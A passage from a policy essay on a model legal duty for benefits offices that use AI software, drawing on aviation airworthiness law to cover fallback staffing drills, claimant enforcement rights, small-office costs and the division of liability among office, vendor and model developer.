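Aviation law has the stricter model. An aircraft's design needs approval before anyone may fly it, and a separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014), then governs whether each aircraft stays fit to fly. An amended version from the European Union (2019) lists three requirements: an authority has approved the maintenance programme, someone has performed and certified the due maintenance, and a review of the aircraft has led to a new certificate. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the operator must ensure that an aircraft flies only when it meets the conditions for airworthiness.

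The rules place this duty on the operator, although another company built the aircraft. An airline cannot excuse a missed inspection by saying the aircraft was well designed. The same division of responsibility suits AI, because the software company can vouch for its design, but only the office using the software knows how many of its staff can sort a claim.

Aviation also reverses the default that use continues, because an aircraft without a valid certificate can't fly. This rule can't carry over completely. A grounded flight delays passengers, but claimants may miss a rent payment if the office has to switch off its software because someone forgot to renew a decision. Under the model duty, the system therefore can't be given new tasks after the expiry date, but the office has 90 days before it must stop using it. The limit on new tasks puts pressure on managers, who usually want to extend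 a system they like, without harming claimants.

The comparison is also limited by a lack of data. Engineers know from experience how quickly many parts wear out and can set inspection intervals to match, but nobody has comparable figures for how quickly caseworkers forget how to sort claims or how often updates to an AI model go wrong. The 12 months in the model duty is therefore a guess, and a legislature should expect to revise it once several years of drill results are available.

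### Whether claimants can enforce the duty

If the office skips its drill and the regulator is too busy to notice, someone else needs the power to object. Gaikwad and colleagues examine how easily a law can leave affected people without that power. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and analysed 49 documents on AI governance from 19 US states. They distinguish procedural visibility, where a government knows what AI it runs and who is responsible, from public contestability, where an affected person can learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge it and have it corrected.

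North Carolina's state policy says that an agency "shall provide notice" to people whom its AI may affect, but also that the policy creates no enforceable right. The agency therefore has a duty, but a benefits claimant who never receives the notice cannot use the policy to demand one. She can appeal against a refusal of benefits through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, but she has little reason to question the software's role if nobody has told her about it.

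Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for anyone drafting such a rule: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm. The first seven clauses of the model duty answer the first two fairly well, since the drill figures show how long claimants would wait. Claimants can read those figures, but the clauses give them nowhere to complain. The sanction helps only if the regulator chooses to act, so the duty as drafted would mostly make harm visible.

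Legislatures can go further by giving people rights and letting them enforce those rights. Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives people rights to notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A North Carolina bill on deepfakes would let injured people sue, but it has not advanced since 2025. For the benefits office, a ninth clause could let any claimant, or an organisation acting for claimants, ask a tribunal to order an overdue drill or review. It could also require the office to tell claimants that it uses the software and where to find the drill figures.

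The usual objection to private enforcement is that lawsuits would consume the money the office needs for caseworkers. That risk would be serious if claimants could seek damages for every shortcoming in a fallback plan, but it is small if the tribunal can only order the office to do what it has failed to do by a set date. The tribunal then only has to decide whether the office did it, such as whether it held its drill, and one successful case is enough for every claimant. A regulator might also object to losing control over its priorities, but it can avoid these cases by enforcing the dates itself.

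A harder objection is that few claimants will use the right. Somebody waiting for a rent payment is unlikely to look up when the office last held a drill. The clause depends on advice centres, unions and journalists, who are better placed to compare published figures across cities. Gaikwad and colleagues accept that an agency duty can work without a private right, but they did not interview residents, so their study can't show how many would use a private right.

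The legal form of the right also affects how long it lasts. Gaikwad and colleagues report that a 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to give notice and an opt-out, and that its replacement in April 2025 removed both. The requirement to keep an inventory of AI systems, which dates from 2020, survived. A right for claimants is therefore more likely to last in a statute than in an office's own policy, although a statute takes longer to pass.

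### Fixed rules or flexible standards

A limit of 2,500 waiting claims is easy to enforce and suits an office that receives 1,200 a day. A town that receives 300 a day could dismiss every trained caseworker and still comply, because only 1,500 claims would pile up during a five-day shutdown. A large city that receives 12,000 a day would have to clear 11,500 a day by hand, so it would have to employ almost as many people as it would need without the software.

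Reed and colleagues find this weakness in detailed process rules generally. Such rules require steps that don't fit some uses, and they miss risks the drafters didn't foresee. Regulators can check whether an organisation completed the steps, but completing them improves safety only if someone predicted the right ones.

A flexible standard, such as a duty to keep an "adequate" fallback, would fit every office. But it would also let each office decide what is adequate, and a small regulator would have to dispute those decisions case by case. Offices would probably learn what counts as adequate only after a shutdown had gone badly.

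Some parts of the duty can be the same everywhere, such as the named person, the yearly drill, the expiry date and the records, because fixed rules on these leave little to argue about. The law could set the size of the fallback as a proportion instead of a number. A limit of two days' intake would allow 2,400 waiting claims in the example, 600 in the small town and 24,000 in the large city. But a two-day backlog matters less for a yearly heating grant than for emergency support, so the regulator should be able to set a stricter limit for particular benefits.

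### The cost for small organisations

The drill costs much less than keeping enough people who can pass it. If the example office has to employ 35 trained caseworkers when 25 would do in normal times, and each costs 50,000 euros a year, the duty costs 500,000 euros a year, or about 1.67 euros for each of the 300,000 claims. That seems a reasonable price for being able to pay people during a failure, but the council may have bought the software to save those ten salaries. It should know the cost before it signs the contract, and it can ask about it when making the recorded decision.

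A drill takes less work in a smaller office, and two caseworkers can hold one in a morning, but the paperwork is nearly the same for two people as for 200. Legislators should therefore simplify the records for small deployers and keep the drill. A standard two-page form could hold the decision, the name, the list of permitted actions and the result of the last drill.

EASA's aviation rules let some operators contract with an approved organisation to manage airworthiness, so they don't need their own department. An approved body could similarly run drills and stop tests for many small towns. The office itself would still have to decide whether to use the system, because otherwise the contractor would become one more outside party with power over it.

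Towns could also share reserve staff. If five offices each lack ten trained people, one travelling team of ten could cover whichever office had to stop. This arrangement fails if all five use software built on the same model, because one bad update could stop all five at once. Reed and colleagues warn of this dependence on a few suppliers in finance. Before accepting a shared team, a regulator should ask which model each town relies on.

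Small deployers also have little power to make a supplier give notice of updates or open its records. Britain's financial regulator has dealt with this problem by requiring firms to obtain certain terms whenever they outsource important services. The supplier must disclose developments that could materially affect its performance, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm and its auditors access. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial services, but they expect AI companies to resist similar promises about agents because agents are so unpredictable. A town that demanded such terms alone would probably fail, but if every public body in the country demanded them, a supplier that refused would lose the whole public-sector market.

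### When each party blames another

Suppose an update makes the claims software wrongly refuse people, and one claimant loses 1,000 euros. The office blames the update. The software company says the office skipped the second check in its instructions, and the developer of the underlying model says the software company should have tested the update before passing it on. All three may be partly right.

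The law does not yet settle such disputes well. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir and the MEP Brando Benifei discuss the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. From December 2026, an EU product-liability directive will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But it covers injury, property damage and data loss, so the claimant could not use it to recover the 1,000 euros.

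It is becoming harder to avoid liability by blaming the AI. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan (2026) explains in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority similarly argued that no human had decided to discriminate against applicants from minorities, but the country's data protection authority rejected this. Neither the California law nor the Dutch decision determines which people should be liable.

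Suppose a court awards the claimant 1,000 euros and finds the office 50% responsible, the software company 30% and the developer 20%. If each owes only its own share, she has to collect from all three, and she loses 300 euros if the software company is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. If she collects from the office, the office bears the 300-euro loss instead.

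It is fairer for the office to pay the claimant first and then recover its suppliers' shares from them, as long as the law gives it a realistic way to do so. The best argument against putting the whole burden on the organisation that uses the system, made by Reed and colleagues, is that it would answer for risks it can neither understand nor control. But the claimant understands and controls those risks even less, and she had no part in choosing the software. The office chose it and could have asked for an indemnity.

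If a party cannot produce a record that the model duty required it to keep, the court could presume that it caused the harm the record would have helped to explain, unless it proves otherwise. A developer that changed its model without notice would have to show that the change was harmless. An office with no record of its second checks would have to show that a check would not have caught the error. A missed drill would not count against the office in a dispute over a wrongly refused claim, because a drill does not affect how the software judges claims, but it would count if claimants lost money during a long shutdown. Srinivasan likewise wants lawmakers to act before harm forces courts to improvise, by requiring the means to trace what AI systems did.

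The presumption does not help against a party that nobody can find or sue. If the software company built its product on a model it downloaded for free, the model's developer may be such a party and may have promised nothing. Axios notes that open models make it even harder to decide who should pay. The software company should then also bear the developer's share, since it chose a model with no supplier behind it. This would raise the price of products built on such models, and some small companies might stop offering them. The alternative is to leave the loss with the city or the claimant, neither of whom chose the model.
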